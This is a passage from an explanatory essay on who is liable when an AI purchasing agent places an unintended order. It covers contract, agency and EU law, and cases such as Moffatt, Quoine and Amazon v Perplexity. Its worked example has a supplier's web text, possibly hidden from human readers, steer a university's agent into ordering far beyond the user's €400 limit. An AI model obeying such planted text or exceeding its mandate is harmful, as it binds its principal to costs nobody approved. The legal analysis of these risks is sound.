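Ana's order is in euros, so a European country's law would probably govern it. But the US rule, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, is a useful place to start because its drafters wrote it for programs that trade with each other. The District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted the Act, a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

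Under the version Massachusetts enacted, Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The university therefore can't escape the order just because nobody there knew about it. The Act's official comments treat such a program as a tool and say the necessary intention comes from the decision to program and use it. They leave courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if programs come to learn and act autonomously.

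Section 14 establishes only that such a contract is possible. Under section 9, an order is attributable to the university if it was the university's act, which includes an act of its program. The supplier can prove this in any manner. B's signature would be strong evidence, but the Act does not create a presumption in its favour.

The university could reply that B exceeded its authority. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the principal gave the agent. Apparent authority, also called ostensible authority, arises when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to believe that the agent has authority, and the outsider reasonably relies on this. For example, if an employer privately forbids a shop manager to place large orders, the manager can still bind the employer to one if the seller had no reason to know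 of the ban.

On that reasoning, the €5,000 credential counts against the university, and Ana's private €400 limit doesn't protect it. If B had presented a credential limited to €400, the supplier would have known the limit and could hardly have relied on B having authority to spend more. But B isn't a legal person, so a court would apply these rules by analogy. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential can itself create apparent authority, including when it misstates what the principal granted.

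Courts and tribunals have already held organisations responsible for what their automated systems did. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "remarkable" and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and concerned a misleading statement, so it only modestly supports enforcing a contract that an agent made.

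*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, is closer to Ana's case. After a fault on Quoine's currency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 250 times its market price. The court held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades, as it had done, even though no person had approved them individually. B2C2's programmer had only set the price in advance, in case market data was missing.

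The university should therefore expect to start from the position that the order binds it.

### Can it recover from the supplier?

The university's best argument is probably the doctrine of mistake. In many legal systems, a buyer can escape a contract if it made a serious mistake about the terms and the seller knew. In *Quoine*, programs made the contracts, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the programmer knew from writing the program until the sale. B2C2's programmer had not known that anyone would trade by mistake, so the trades stood.

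The same test could help the university if someone at the supplier wrote the passage to make buyers' agents order too much, because the supplier would then have known of the mistake before B made it. The university has a much weaker case if a copywriter wrote the passage carelessly. The test fits C poorly, because a language model composes its own replies. Blycha and colleagues observe that treating a programmer's intention as the program's becomes harder to justify the further the program departs from what its operator expected.

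The United Nations trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, with an optional rule for this problem. A party can't rely on an automated action if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. For example, a supplier might not be able to rely on an automated order for 100 boxes from a laboratory that always buys ten. The rule applies only in countries that enact it.

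The university could also claim that the supplier misled it. "Sold only in hundreds" would be a false statement of fact, which is a familiar ground for cancelling a contract. "Purchasing systems should order by the hundred" is closer to advice. If the supplier had hidden the text from human readers, that would suggest it intended to deceive, but it is untested whether deceiving a program counts as deceiving the organisation that runs it.

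Section 10 of the US Act offers another way out of a mistaken order. The official comment gives the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets but whose own computer system changes the number to 1,000. The buyer can cancel if the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting such changes, only the buyer followed it, and it would have revealed the change to the seller. Suppose the university and the supplier agree that both will compare each order with the requester's signed request. If the university sends Ana's request and the supplier skips the comparison, the university has a good argument for cancelling. The supplier could answer that B composed a new order rather than altering an existing one in transmission. The university's argument depends on an agreed procedure, so it is worth including one in the contract with a regular supplier.

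### Does Ana answer for anything?

Ana is not a party to the contract. She requested supplies for a university, which the supplier knew was the buyer, and an employee in that position normally doesn't owe the price. Her name in a token or log doesn't change this, because it records whose request B was handling, not who promised to pay.

She may still have to answer to her employer. If she set a €400 limit through a system the university told her to use, it is hard to see what she did wrong. The university would have a stronger complaint if she had connected an unapproved agent or confirmed 100 boxes on her phone without reading the message.

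If Ana had sent A to buy something for herself, she would be the principal, and the order would probably bind her just as B's order binds the university. Section 10 also lets individuals undo their own errors, such as typos, when they deal with a company's program, but not errors made by their agents. In the EU, a consumer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so there would often be no need to investigate what the agent did. The university does not have this right because it is a professional buyer.

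### Signatures and seals in the EU

The EU's eIDAS regulation sets the legal weight of electronic evidence. The strongest forms are "qualified", meaning they depend on a provider that a national authority supervises.

| Form of evidence | Who makes it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary electronic signature or seal | A person signs, an organisation seals | A court can't reject it solely because it is electronic or not qualified |
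| Qualified signature | A human being | The same effect as a handwritten signature |
| Qualified seal | An organisation | A presumption that the data is intact and came from that organisation |
| Qualified timestamp | A qualified provider | A presumption that the time is accurate and the data intact |
| Qualified electronic ledger, added in 2024 | A qualified provider | A presumption that the entries are intact and in the right order |

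An agent can't hold a signature or a seal in its own right, because the regulation defines a signatory as a natural person and the creator of a seal as a legal person, and B is neither. But B can operate the university's seal, much as a server can issue sealed invoices. The sealed order is then evidence about the university, with B serving only as a tool for applying the seal.

Using Ana's signature this way is riskier. A qualified signature builds on an advanced one, which requires a key that the signatory can use under their sole control "with a high level of confidence". If A could trigger Ana's signing key without asking her, the supplier would struggle to show that she had sole control. A seal requires the organisation to have control of the key, but not sole control, so it suits an agent's routine orders better.

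B's SPIFFE certificate isn't a qualified certificate, so a court would weigh B's signature like any other evidence. Even a qualified seal would create a presumption only about where the order came from and whether anyone had changed it. The regulation creates no presumption that Ana wanted 100 boxes, and the technical criticism of "non-repudiation" similarly implies that a valid signature doesn't prove she did.

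### Duties to keep logs and to disclose an agent

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include deciding who gets a university place or a job. Buying pipette tips isn't listed, so B is probably outside the logging rules, although an agent that ranked the university's applicants would be covered. Article 12 also doesn't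 require a delegation chain, so a log could comply without recording who passed the job to whom.

Article 50 has a separate disclosure rule, which has applied since August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If B emailed a sales clerk, the clerk would have to be able to tell that B was an AI. The rule does not cover B's exchange with C, because there is no person on the other side, and it does not require B to reveal whose agent it is in either case.

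### Amazon against unidentified agents

The leading court dispute about agents that don't identify themselves concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. A browser normally sends each website a short label, the user-agent string. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

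In March 2026, Amazon won an order that would have kept Perplexity's Comet assistant out of its customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order within days and overturned it on 4 August. Rijo (2026) explains the reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The federal computer-crime statute punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Comet runs on the user's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon directly, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

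In a narrow ruling, the court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The result might be different for an agent that contacts the shop from its provider's servers, so evidence of which machine sent a request could matter in court as well as in an audit.

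The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, just after blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from its shop (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords. Amazon's message to Muse users refers to its conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

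That wording suggests that the customer is responsible. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what happens to users if Perplexity is not responsible, since Amazon might bring claims against them. The court had worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

### Does traceable identity make liability workable?

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. A victim can't sue an operator nobody can find, and an insurer can't easily price a risk without knowing which agents a customer runs. Under strict liability, an operator pays even if it took every care. Blycha and colleagues add that this would discourage the use of agents unless operators could manage and insure the risk.

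One reply is that many agents won't carry any identification. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that an agent working in a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. A valid login is evidence of who controls the account, but it doesn't show that a person performed the action. He recommends also limiting the actions, with spending caps, fresh confirmation, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. These measures would have helped the university whether or not B had a certificate.

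A more serious objection is that a clear trace can lead people to blame whoever is easiest to name, such as the last signer (here the university's program) or a user who pressed "approve". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Requiring Ana to sign every order would produce strong evidence against her without giving her much more control over B.

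The trace also doesn't show who could have prevented the harm, only that the university's program signed the order. US courts sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would avoid. Suppose B places 10,000 orders a year and one in 1,000 goes wrong as Ana's did, at €3,420 each. The expected loss is €34,200 a year. A check that costs €5,000 a year and stops nine in ten of the bad orders would avoid €30,780 of that loss, so the university looks careless for not having one. But the supplier could have deleted the passage in a minute, and the company that hosts B's model might have made it more resistant to such passages for thousands of customers.

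The university couldn't defend itself by calling B unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues argue that the law requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens, and published incidents have made it foreseeable that an agent might exceed its instructions.

In two US cases, the parties were known but liability was still disputed. In *Mobley v Workday*, a judge in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent, so the employer using the software might not be the only one responsible. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the intrusion at Hugging Face. Investigators had already connected that intrusion to OpenAI, and the state's case is about whether the company had adequate safeguards.

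Blycha and colleagues propose much more than identification. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would enter each agent in an independent registry and tie it to at least one legally responsible person or organisation. The agent would not become a legal person. Contracts and mandates would be written in both ordinary language and code, and a "legal interlock" would check each action against them and allow it, deny it or refer it to someone else. An agent could create another only if its mandate permitted this and the new agent was registered before it acted.

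They argue that such infrastructure is a precondition for legal and economic systems that include autonomous machines. That claim is too strong today, since the tribunal in *Moffatt* and the court in *Quoine* assigned responsibility without a registry. The argument is more persuasive for agents whose operators are unknown, or that act too often for courts to examine each dispute. But unknown operators are also the least likely to register, and an agent built outside the system would have no interlock to stop it.

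The registry would add little in the case of Ana's order, because the supplier already knew that the university ran B. The interlock could have refused the order if someone had written Ana's €400 limit into B's mandate for that job. Blycha and colleagues plan an experiment to compare the harm that agents cause with and without parts of AULA.
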